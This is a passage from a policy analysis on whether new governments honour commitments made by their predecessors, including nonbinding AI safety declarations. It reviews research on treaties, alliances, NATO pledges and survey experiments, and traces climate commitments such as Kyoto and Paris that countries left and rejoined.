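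Legislatures, courts and civil servants can also obstruct a leader who wants a change. Congress stopped Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia in his first term, and a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. Such obstruction works best when the law requires a legislature to act or gives a court something to enforce. A nonbinding declaration gives courts and legislatures almost nothing to enforce, so only civil servants are left to resist, and they can slow a leader down but can rarely refuse.

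Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. Alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 show that democracies allied with one another more often agree only to consult in a crisis, and that their defence pacts more often limit the conditions under which they must fight. Cautious promises like these are easier for a new leader to keep. The choice of easier promises therefore explains part of democracies' steadiness, but it is hard to say how much.

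Mattes suggests that trade is the exception because it is highly salient and has clear winners and losers. AI policy may become more like trade as it affects more companies and workers. The period covered is also a reason for caution, since the data end in 2018, five years before the first AI declaration. In Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, Leeds said that Brexit and the changes under Trump "may be exceptions" to a century-long pattern.

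### Treaties signed but not yet ratified

Many treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, which may be years after a leader signed. Until then, the state is obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose but need not carry out its terms. A leader who takes office during this period is in a position a little like that of one who inherits a nonbinding declaration.

Böhmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, studied multilateral treaties since the Cold War. He counted only successors who relied on different social groups from their predecessors, and only cases in which the predecessor had plausibly supported ratification, since otherwise the successor would have no such policy to abandon. He found that ratification became less likely after such a change, and the result held up in further tests.

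So a predecessor's signature doesn't commit a new coalition to ratifying a treaty. But some of the effect could have another cause. A treaty that a supportive leader failed to ratify may already have faced strong opposition at home, which may also have helped the successor to win. A change of leader can also restart ratification. Vignoli and Onderco, who study the influence of government ideology on ratification, point to Brazil, where work on ratifying the treaty banning nuclear weapons stopped under Jair Bolsonaro and resumed under his left-wing successor.

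### Withdrawing soldiers

Governments can usually withdraw troops from a military coalition without breaking a treaty, but their allies see them do it. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) covers 143 troop contributions by 62 states to 43 operations, excluding the state that led each operation. In 33 cases, the contributing state changed its leader during the mission. Nineteen contributions ended early, defined as the state withdrawing its troops or changing their mission before the lead state did and in disagreement with it.

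A change of leader raised the probability of an early exit by about 10 percentage points on average, which is large when only 13 percent of all contributions ended that way. Leadership changes don't happen at random, so Pilster and colleagues also paired each of the 33 cases with a similar contribution whose leader had stayed in office. In the paired data the effect was between 11 and 28 points, depending on the model. They also estimated the probability of early withdrawal for a typical contribution:

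| Contributing state | New leader | Same leader |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no election during the mission | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Democracy, election during the mission | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Nondemocracy, no election | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| Nondemocracy, election | 6.2% | 2.8% |

A new leader roughly doubles the risk in every row, although for a democracy with no election the increase is less than one point. An election triples a democracy's risk whether or not the leader changes. Paul Keating's government, for example, insisted on bringing Australian troops home early from Somalia so that the opposition could not criticize the mission before the March 1993 election. A leader may drop a commitment to avoid being replaced, which a study of turnover alone would miss.

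Nineteen withdrawals are very few for a model with fourteen explanatory variables, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Only two democracies in the data withdrew after a change of governing party (Italy from Lebanon and Ireland from Cyprus), too few to test whether the supporting coalition mattered. Pilster and colleagues also note that a war that is going badly might both bring down a leader and lead to the withdrawal of troops.

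The paper illustrates its argument with the Vietnam War. Park Chung-hee ruled South Korea throughout its involvement and kept troops there until the United States stopped fighting in 1973. Australia had four prime ministers in that time, all from the Liberal Party. The third, John Gorton, doubted the policy of confronting communism far from home and announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969. CHISOLS would show no change of coalition in Australia, though the change of leader clearly mattered. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States had begun withdrawing its own soldiers in the summer of 1969, and South Korea was earning much more from the war than Australia was.

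Findings from the Iraq war are weaker. Pilster and colleagues report that an earlier study by Tago of withdrawals between 2003 and 2006 found that leadership change alone didn't make withdrawal more likely, although states were more likely to leave in election months. Mello's *Paths towards coalition defection* concludes that a new leader led to early withdrawal only when that leader was on the left and had no election coming up. The leaders who withdrew troops were often the ones who had sent them. Together, these studies suggest that a change of leader endangers a commitment mostly when the new leader disagrees with it, and that replacing the person who made a promise isn't usually enough to end it.

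### A null result on arms orders

Mehrl expected new leaders to disrupt the arms trade because a supplier can't be sure what a new leader will do with its weapons, and may cut back after seeing that leader change alliances or UN votes. He tested this with data from 1950 to 2022 on pairs of countries where one had recently bought major weapons from the other. Myanmar in 2022, for example, was paired with 11 earlier suppliers. He compared the probability of a new order in years after a change of leader with that in other years, allowing for fixed differences between pairs and for worldwide trends.

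Mehrl found that a new leader had no significant effect in any of the four main models. A new coalition had a significant effect in only one, where it lowered the probability of an order by 1.5 percentage points, which he considers too small to matter. The results were similar for autocracies, for those in which one person holds nearly all the power, and for a country's largest suppliers.

Mehrl suggests that arms suppliers keep selling to keep their influence over the new government. He didn't test this, but it fits China's continued supply of weapons to Myanmar after the 2021 coup. If he is right, a relationship can survive a hostile successor because the other side works to preserve it, which gives some support to the argument about useful agencies and networks. But both sides gain something immediate from an arms deal, and it's unclear how many AI declarations offer a new government anything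 comparable.

### What states lose by leaving

States rarely leave international organisations formally. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined 493 organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, few relative to the number of memberships. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when other states had already left. Nationalism wasn't the main driver over the whole period, although many commentators had blamed nationalist governments for the exits of the 2010s.

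Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) extends the data to 198 states, 534 organisations and more than a century. It treats exit largely as a bargaining tool that dissatisfied states use, or threaten to use, to get an organisation to change. This reason for leaving hardly applies to a declaration that has no budget, staff or voting rules to bargain over. The book also finds that leaving damages a state's reputation and its cooperation with others elsewhere. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) similarly finds that withdrawing from treaties harms later cooperation between states.

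These findings are the best statistical support for reputational costs, but a version of the screening problem applies to them. A government that leaves one organisation may be losing interest in cooperation generally. It would then sign fewer agreements even if nobody held the exit against it. Separating the two explanations requires evidence that partners wanted to cooperate less, which counts of agreements alone don't provide.

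Research on alliances deals more directly with how partners react to broken commitments. *Previous commitments & future promises*, a 2009 conference paper, observes that most studies had asked whether allies fight when called upon, and few had asked how a broken commitment affects a state's later ones. It cites Gibler's 2008 work, which emphasises reputation, as a recent exception. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states keep making alliances with unreliable partners but take precautions. They tend to bring these partners into multilateral alliances, which spread the risk, and when they have a bilateral alliance with one, they sign more alliances with other states as insurance. A state that breaks a commitment may therefore find that partners still deal with it but depend on it less. That effect would be slow, and a leader with a few years in office could easily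 ignore it.

These datasets all record announced exits or broken treaties, so they would miss a government that quietly stopped acting on a declaration.

### Whether commitments constrain or only screen

The clearest dispute over screening concerns a commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members can choose whether to accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, under which they promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade and similar transactions without the IMF's approval. Members that had not accepted it could keep existing restrictions. Researchers therefore had a large group of states that had made the commitment and many that hadn't, which the AI declarations don't provide.

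Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), found that governments that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict payments. She attributed this mainly to reputation in markets. A government that breaks such a promise frightens investors, and the damage is greater if competing countries are keeping theirs. Consistent with this, governments were more likely to accept the obligation and comply with it when others in their region did. Pressure from the IMF seemed to matter much less.

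Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed the same commitment. The Fund had long encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, so those that accepted were already unlikely to want them. Simmons had allowed for measurable differences such as economic conditions, but von Stein argued that unmeasured ones, including a government's private intentions, could also explain both why countries accepted and why they later complied. When she used a statistical model that estimates the influence of these hidden factors, the effect of the legal commitment mostly disappeared.

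Simmons and von Stein disagree about why states that accept a commitment comply more often than states that don't. They divide the gap differently between the effect of the commitment itself and screening, which means that states already likely to comply are more likely to accept. For example, suppose 90 of 100 states that accepted comply, while only 50 of 100 that didn't accept behave the same way. If 80 of the 100 that accepted would have complied anyway, screening accounts for 30 points of the 40-point gap and the commitment for 10.

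Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal issue with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, as in the example above, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. They also argued that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about the hidden factors, and that modest changes to it could alter the result. When they compared states that had accepted Article VIII with similar states that hadn't, they found effects close to those Simmons had originally found.

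The reply is more convincing on the first point than on the second. Matching similar states removes bias from differences that researchers can measure, but von Stein's complaint was about differences they can't measure. Her method addresses those only if its assumptions are true, and nobody can check them directly. After this exchange, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to quite large, even though the promise was binding, the data were public, many states had made the promise and many had not, and markets punished a breach quickly. Studies of the AI declarations have none of these advantages.

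### The few studies of nonbinding pledges

Almost all the data above concern binding or formal commitments, such as treaties and membership of organisations. Abandoning a declaration would probably harm a state less than the estimates for leaving formal commitments suggest, since breaking a nonbinding promise should hurt its reputation less. The steadiness of democracies may not extend to declarations. But these studies can't show that declarations have no effect, because they didn't examine any.

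In a long-running project, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects commitments from each year's summit of seven large democracies and scores what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for noncompliance. The group averages the scores and converts the average into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so an average of +0.5 becomes 75 percent. Overall scores have usually been around 75 percent.

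That is less impressive than it sounds, because a government that made a half-hearted start on every promise would score 50 percent. Members also get credit for actions they would have taken anyway. In the example of 100 signatories, this kind of scoring would reveal the 90 but could not reveal the 80. It does show which promises governments ignore completely, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

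NATO's spending pledge is the closest statistically studied parallel to a declaration inherited by a new government. At the 2014 Wales summit, members that spent less than 2 percent of GDP on defence said they would "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. The pledge was political and had no penalties. *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?* (Blum and Potrafke, 2020) uses data on members' military spending from 2010 to 2018 and separates large changes of government, from left to right or the reverse, from small ones, such as from centre to left or right.

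Among countries below NATO's two-percent target, military spending as a share of GDP grew more slowly in those that had a large change of government. In the ifo Institute's *Three more countries soon to meet NATO's two-percent target* (2019), the two researchers say that new leaders often seem indifferent to pledges their predecessors made abroad. In another ifo press release, Potrafke adds that agreements need to give governments a reason to comply even after power changes hands, particularly where there are no sanctions.

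The evidence is suggestive but limited, because NATO had fewer than thirty members and the data include only four years after the pledge. Left-wing governments may also spend less on defence regardless of what their predecessors signed. The study shows that the pledge didn't erase the difference in spending between old and new governments, but not whether the new ones would have spent even less without it.

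Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably advanced NATO's 2 percent spending target more than any change of government had set it back. Scholz soon promised to raise German spending to 2 percent, though by late 2023 his government had backed away from committing to that level every year, as Mattes notes. NATO has since adopted a 5 percent target, which Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026), in *Can Europe Deliver NATO's Five Percent?*, attribute to shifting American priorities. Of that, 1.5 points can go to broader purposes such as infrastructure and cybersecurity, so a government that inherits the pledge and dislikes it could meet part of it by relabelling existing spending.

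## Experiments on how publics and firms react to broken commitments

Governments choose which agreements to join, which is why Simmons and von Stein could not settle how much a commitment matters. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher randomly assigns who encounters the commitment. Most of the relevant work uses survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of an invented news story and say what they think of the government's conduct. If people approve less when the story mentions an earlier promise to do the opposite, the promise caused the difference, unless it is due to chance. These experiments estimate how much people mind a broken promise, but not whether a government would change course as a result.

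### Leaders who back down from threats

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour while the United States stayed out. In some versions, the president had first threatened to use force. People who read those versions were about 16 percentage points more likely to disapprove of the president than people who read versions with no threat, and the gap grew with the level of escalation.

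Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, points out that the two versions differ in more than consistency. Someone who dislikes military threats may disapprove because the president made one, and someone who favours force may disapprove because the president did nothing. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, add that Tomz did not compare the support a president loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war, which could be greater.

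An AI declaration is closer to a promise of restraint than to a threat. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) adapted Tomz's design to a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, and found that Americans disapproved of that too. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) reports that a later attempt to replicate this result failed, so the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may depend on the time and context.

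### People who already have a view of the policy

Chaudoin's experiment separates dislike of a broken agreement from dislike of the policy that breaks it. In 2012 he recruited about 3,500 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read that a European firm was underselling an American maker of metal brackets and that the president had restricted imports to save American jobs. Some also read a randomly chosen argument against the restrictions, which was either that they violated trade agreements and would lead to a WTO lawsuit, that they would cost construction jobs, or simply that they would do more harm than good.

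With no argument against the restrictions, 68.8 percent approved of the president's decision. The broken agreement reduced approval to 58.0 percent, a fall of 10.8 points. The argument about construction jobs reduced it to 67.5 percent and the empty argument to 64.5 percent, and neither fall was statistically significant. Chaudoin then divided people by their general opinion of free trade:

| Opinion of free trade | Approval, no argument against | Approval, agreement broken | Change in points |
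|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

He concludes that a broken agreement matters mainly to people who have no settled view of the policy. In his table, the effect is about 9 points larger among people with no opinion than among supporters of free trade, but the significance levels he reports imply a standard error of about 9 points for that gap, so it could easily be due to chance. A follow-up experiment somewhat supports his conclusion. Among people he had prompted to think about jobs lost to trade, the broken agreement reduced approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points among people he had not prompted.

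In the last row, the level of approval is more striking than the change, since almost nine in ten opponents of free trade approved of the restrictions even after reading that they broke an agreement. A government hostile to AI safety commitments has little to fear from its own supporters if they oppose those commitments as strongly. Chaudoin also cites Kenya, where the International Criminal Court began proceedings against six politicians over the violence that followed the 2007 election. In a 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the Nyanza region were happy about this, compared with 44 percent in the Central region. Kenya's ratification of the court's treaty applied equally to both regions, so he attributes the difference to people's views of the accused.

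Fewer people probably have fixed opinions about international AI testing than about trade, so a broken promise on AI might sway more people than one on trade, provided they heard about it.

### Voluntary pledges on climate change

The Paris Agreement offers a closer comparison with the AI declarations because its members set their own emissions targets and face no penalty for missing them. *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020) surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018. Some read that a future US government had joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent, and others that it had refused to join. All respondents then chose between policies.

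The pledge raised support for a 25 percent cut over doing nothing from 64 to 78 percent. When the alternative was a cheaper 10 percent cut, it raised support for the larger cut from 36 to 65 percent. Among Republicans, support for the larger cut over doing nothing rose from 46 to 66 percent. These effects are large, but the comparison probably exaggerates them. In the version without the pledge, the government had publicly refused to make one, which may have turned some people against action. The survey also labelled each policy as honouring or violating the pledge, and a successor is unlikely to label its own policies this way.

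Some respondents also read that the agreement contained no legal or economic penalties, but this made no difference to their answers. This suggests that people don't need to believe a promise is enforceable to want the government to keep it. However, nobody read about an agreement with penalties, so the experiment didn't compare binding and nonbinding promises. Tingley and Tomz also note that people may have assumed the agreement was voluntary without being told.

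Chaudoin came close to the same comparison in another follow-up with about 500 people. He gave them different reasons to object to breaking the trade agreements: that the United States would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, or that the WTO would rule the restrictions illegal. Each reduced approval by 10 to 12 points, although the effect of going back on one's word narrowly missed statistical significance. They all read about binding trade agreements, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged a purely political promise.

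The size of a pledge also mattered. In a further experiment with 1,248 people, Tingley and Tomz told some participants of a 10 percent pledge and the others of a 30 percent pledge. Among those told of the 10 percent pledge, support for the 25 percent cut over the 10 percent cut was 28 percent, compared with 36 percent with no pledge. The small pledge had made the smaller cut look sufficient. The 30 percent pledge was also less effective than a 25 percent pledge, because neither policy would have met it. The Seoul leaders' support for "existing and ongoing efforts" on AI safety institutes resembles the 10 percent pledge, since a successor could keep a small institute and say that nothing more was promised.

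### Criticism from other countries

The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no enforcement, so partners who object to a successor government's conduct can do little more than criticise it. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz 2022) tested whether foreign criticism reduces domestic approval. The study surveyed 2,884 American adults, again about a US pledge to cut emissions by 25 percent, and varied what the government did and whether "many countries" said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

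| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism from other countries affected approval only when the government had done part of what it promised. Without criticism, a government that made the full cut instead of the small one would gain 9 points of approval. If other countries criticised only governments that fell short, the gain would be about 30 points. Criticism of the small cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

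Tingley and Tomz tested two government replies to criticism on further samples of about 1,200 people each. An apology with a promise to do better reduced the damage from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16. This reply worked better among Republicans and Independents, and backfired among Democrats. A hostile government that cares mainly about its own party would probably choose the defiant reply. In a fourth experiment, with 2,878 people, it made little difference whether the critics were allies.

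A new government that keeps a shrunken AI testing office but ignores the rest of a declaration roughly resembles the government that cut emissions by 5 percent. Foreign criticism might therefore harm it more than it would harm a government that had closed the office, because the public might already dislike the closure. But people in the climate experiment saw two numbers, 5 and 25 percent, that made the shortfall obvious. The AI declarations contain no such numbers, and partners who depend on American testing may prefer not to criticise.

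These results seem to conflict with Chaudoin's finding that opinions of the policy matter more than consistency, since the climate pledge influenced people in every party. This may be partly because members of the same party hold different views on climate, whereas Chaudoin asked directly about trade. His respondents also judged a decision the president had already made, while people in the pledge experiment chose what the government should do next.

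### Voters and announced exits

Proposing to leave an international organisation can win a candidate votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, used four US surveys to test how people respond to withdrawal and to candidates who propose it. Support for international cooperation tended to divide along party lines. Americans were more likely to favour leaving an organisation when they read that leaving served the national interest, and both the withdrawal and how a candidate presented it affected whom they would vote for. A large share of the public still valued membership, even in organisations with obvious faults.

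Leaders may also change their supporters' minds by withdrawing from an agreement. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* describes a working paper on the United States and Argentina in which signals of withdrawal weakened public support for the Paris Agreement, especially among supporters of the leader who was withdrawing. If the same is true of AI declarations, researchers can't treat the domestic backlash to an exit as fixed, because the announcement may reduce it.

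### Whether observers blame the leader or the state

Foreign reactions to a successor depend on whether a reputation belongs to the leader or the country. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, ran two survey experiments, one with an abstract scenario and one with a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. They found large reputations for countries and moderate ones for leaders. They argue that a leader's reputation matters more when the leader has more influence over the decision.

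On this evidence, a successor inherits much, but not all, of the country's reputation. In the worked example above, s, the share of blame that passes to the successor, would therefore lie between 0 and 1 and might well be large. The effect of a leader's influence suggests that s would be smaller for declarations than for treaties. One leader can usually sign a declaration without consulting the legislature, so observers have more reason to see it as that leader's own promise. This is an inference, because research on leaders' reputations mostly concerns resolve, meaning willingness to stand firm in a crisis, rather than whether governments keep cooperative promises.

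Lupton (2021), in *Reputation for Resolve*, argues that new leaders build reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. Her chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* qualifies this with a survey experiment on how people judge a new leader. The only contextual factors that consistently mattered were the state's reputation and its interest in the dispute. So a new leader's own words and conduct matter, but people interpret them in light of the state's past behavior.

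Takei studied a promise with no legal force, China's long-standing commitment to a "peaceful rise". In May 2024 he asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information lowered the share who found China's future commitments believable by 18 percentage points. It lowered the share for Japan, an American ally, by 5 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

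The commitment to a peaceful rise dates from the time of Hu Jintao, who left office more than a decade before the survey. Americans were still willing to hold it against China, which fits the idea that reputation belongs to the state. But Takei's story mentioned no change of leader, and respondents may have been judging a rival they already distrusted. Despite the loss of trust, he also found no significant fall in willingness to work with either government, and partners who distrust a government but keep working with it barely penalize it.

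A domestic penalty can also reassure foreigners if they expect it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 how people in another country would judge a leader who threatened a US military base and then backed down. Respondents expected the leader's approval to be 28.6 points lower than if the leader had made no threat, with about the same fall in a dictatorship as in a democracy. Foreigners may therefore overestimate how far voters will hold a leader to a promise, especially one the leader did not make.

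### Firms and international standards

Survey respondents lose nothing by their answers, so it helps to also study what people do when money is at stake. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) reports an experiment on firms that set up companies for clients. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, recommends that such firms establish who their clients are, but its recommendations are not a treaty. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company with confidential ownership and emailed more than a thousand firms around the world. Some of the emails, chosen at random, mentioned the international standards.

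Firms that received the reminder were not significantly more likely to demand proper identification, which suggests that quoting soft law may not change behaviour by itself. This is only a partial test, because the reminder came from a customer who wanted to avoid the rules, and firms might have responded differently to a regulator. Firms also have less reason than governments to worry about their standing with other states.

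### Opinion on AI agreements

Research on public opinion about AI governance mostly concerns what people want. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that Americans rated US dominance in AI very important, yet preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships oversee AI. Li (2026) found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* that geopolitical rivalry shapes which actors people trust to govern AI, although people who favour international cooperation are more trusting even of rivals. In a poll by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 74 percent of Americans wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with almost no difference between the parties.

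If opinions of the policy drive reactions to broken commitments, as Chaudoin argues, this support would make announcing an exit from the declarations less attractive than it is on climate, where the parties disagree. But people can favour international oversight without knowing that their government has endorsed any, or without caring much if it withdraws that endorsement.

### What invented stories leave out

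The biggest difference between these experiments and real politics is that every participant learns about the promise. Takei assumed that most of his respondents would not know of China's and Japan's earlier commitments, though both countries are often in the news. The Bletchley Declaration is probably much less familiar to voters. Suppose breaking it would lower a government's approval by 10 points among people who know about it, and that 2 percent do. Its overall approval would then fall by 0.2 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Tingley and Tomz accept that their results show how citizens would react if they heard the criticism.

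Unlike real news, the climate stories also described "the US government" without naming a president or a party. A real president would defend the decision, and supporters would hear that defence first. Researchers usually measure opinion within minutes of the story, so they don't know whether the effect would last until an election. People in the climate experiments judged a policy, and Tingley and Tomz note that the effects might have been smaller if they had measured approval of particular politicians, which depends on many other things.

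Using hypothetical stories is probably a smaller problem. Tingley and Tomz cite research that finds few differences between people's reactions to real and hypothetical scenarios. Using ordinary citizens in place of officials may not matter much either, at least for judgements of resolve. Takei and colleagues cite a study in which results from the American public largely held for members of the Israeli parliament who deal with foreign policy.

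### An experiment on an inherited promise

None of the experiments described here tests reactions to a successor who breaks a predecessor's nonbinding pledge. The simplest test would need four versions of a story in which a government closes its AI testing office. The leader would be either newly elected or in office all along, and the story would either mention a declaration endorsing such offices, signed before the election, or mention no declaration. No version should describe a refusal to sign, for the reason that complicates the Paris comparison.

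Suppose 50 percent of people approve of the closure when there was no declaration, whoever is in office. Suppose also that approval is 38 percent when the leader had signed a declaration, and 46 percent when a new leader's predecessor had signed it. Breaking the promise then lowers approval by 12 points for the leader who made it and by 4 points for one who inherited it. An experiment would need about 1,225 people for each of its four versions, or 4,900 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 8-point difference between these drops at the usual 5 percent significance level. To have the same chance of detecting the 4-point drop, it would need about 2,450 people for each of the two versions with a new leader. Most of the experiments above are smaller than this.

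Further experiments could vary whether the new leader comes from the same party, whether the promise was a treaty or a declaration, and whether the government announces its exit or quietly stops honoring the promise. Researchers should also interview people again a few weeks later.

Researchers should survey a second sample from partner countries, preferably officials who deal with the government being studied, and ask whether they would share test results with it or sign its next declaration. Researchers could use the answers to estimate how much partners blame a new leader for breaking a predecessor's promise. That blame matters more than approval at home when the new leader's own voters welcome the break.

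## Climate, migration and reproductive health commitments left and rejoined

Governments of opposing parties have left and rejoined the same commitments on climate, migration and reproductive health, sometimes within days of taking office. Some of these commitments were treaties and others were nonbinding declarations, so the cases give a rough idea of how much difference it makes whether a commitment is legally binding.

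| Commitment | Government | Left or refused to join | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol (treaty) | United States | Rejected March 2001 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | Australia | Refused to ratify June 2002 | Ratified December 2007 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Canada | Notice December 2011, effective December 2012 | No |
| Paris Agreement (treaty) | United States | Notice November 2019, effective November 2020 | February 2021 |
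| Paris Agreement | United States | Notice January 2025, effective January 2026 | No |
| UN climate convention (treaty) | United States | Notice February 2026, effective February 2027 | No |
| Global Compact for Migration (nonbinding) | Brazil | January 2019 | January 2023 |
| Geneva Consensus Declaration (nonbinding) | United States | February 2021 | January 2025 |
| Geneva Consensus Declaration | Brazil | January 2023 | No |

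### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. Clinton had been unable to get it ratified, so Bush's decision is weak evidence of how a successor will treat a promise the country could have kept.

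The American decision had a larger effect on the other members. The protocol could take effect only when its members accounted for at least 55 percent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4 percent. Without either country the total could reach only 46.5 percent, so Russia could now block the protocol. Russia, Japan and Canada used their stronger position to win generous credits for their forests, and the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization a few months before Russia ratified. The protocol took effect in February 2005, with weaker limits than its members had first intended.

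Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. The Liberals were far from meeting that commitment when they lost power to Stephen Harper's Conservatives in 2006, with emissions roughly a quarter above the 1990 level. Harper led a minority government, and in 2007 the opposition parties passed a law requiring the government to plan how to meet the target. A court declined to enforce the law. After Harper won a majority in 2011, his government announced Canada's withdrawal from the protocol, and Parliament repealed the law the next year.

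Kyoto's rules required a country that missed its emissions limit to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the following period. Canada avoided this penalty by leaving two weeks before the first period ended, though it had already refused to accept a limit for the next one, so there would have been no limit to deduct the penalty from. Other governments criticised the exit but did little else. Canada kept reporting its emissions every year because it remained in the underlying UN climate convention, and provinces such as British Columbia and Quebec kept pricing carbon under their own laws.

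Australia is an example of screening in reverse. John Howard's government refused to ratify Kyoto but said it would still meet Australia's target, which allowed emissions to rise to 8 percent above their 1990 level. Kevin Rudd ratified on his first day as prime minister in December 2007, and Australia met the target. Ratification probably changed little, since the target was easy and Howard had also planned to meet it. The next hostile government, under Tony Abbott, stayed in the protocol but repealed Labor's carbon price in 2014.

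### Which parts of the Paris Agreement bind

The 2015 Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it binds its parties mainly to procedure. Each party must submit a national climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan, and report its emissions and progress. Developed countries must provide climate finance, although the agreement sets no amount for each. No party has a legal duty to reach the emissions target in its own plan, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot penalize parties.

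On the last day of the Paris talks, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on developed countries' emissions targets, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the United States had also insisted in 1992 that the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change's aim of returning developed countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 be nonbinding.

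A US president who disliked the Paris Agreement could therefore have stayed in it and legally ignored the American target, as long as the country filed its plans and reports. Donald Trump instead announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, as he had promised in his campaign.

### The American exits since 2017

A party to the Paris Agreement can give notice of withdrawal only after three years of membership, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The agreement took effect in November 2016, so the United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. It left that day, and Joe Biden's administration rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Although Trump had announced the withdrawal in June 2017, the United States was therefore outside the agreement for 107 days, 77 of them during his presidency.

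The delay preserved membership and some reporting, but not the policy. Trump said in 2017 that the United States would immediately stop implementing its climate plan, and his administration began repealing the federal rules that supported it. American officials still took part constructively in meetings of the 1992 convention, according to Just Security, and the government kept filing its annual emissions inventory.

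The second exit was quicker because the three-year wait was over. The formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), is dated 27 January 2025, a week after Trump returned to office, and the withdrawal took effect exactly a year later. This time his administration stopped cooperating while the United States was still a party to both treaties. In 2025, it failed to submit the country's mandatory emissions report and, as Scientific American reports, sent no delegation to that year's UN climate talks in Brazil. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency had still prepared the emissions report that year, and a campaign group obtained it through a freedom-of-information request and published it.

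On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the 1992 convention too. His memorandum described withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in or fund them, which is closer to a lapse than to a formal exit. The formal notice came seven weeks later, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date the exit takes effect. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that the United States was the first country to announce that it wanted to leave the convention.

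The Senate approved the convention in 1992 by voice vote with no opposition, but that has not made it harder for a president to leave. Most American legal scholars think a president may withdraw alone from a treaty the Senate approved, if the treaty allows withdrawal and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. The courts have never settled the question. Because the convention is binding, the United States' partners had a year's warning, and domestic opponents of withdrawal had a year to object.

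Returning will take longer than it did in 2021 because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. Accession to the convention takes effect after 90 days and accession to the Paris Agreement after another 30, so a president who began the process on taking office in January 2029 could complete both in May. The two lawyers writing for Just Security argue that the Senate's 1992 approval still stands, in which case no new vote would be needed. If a court or a later Senate disagreed, a president who wanted to rejoin might need 67 Senate votes.

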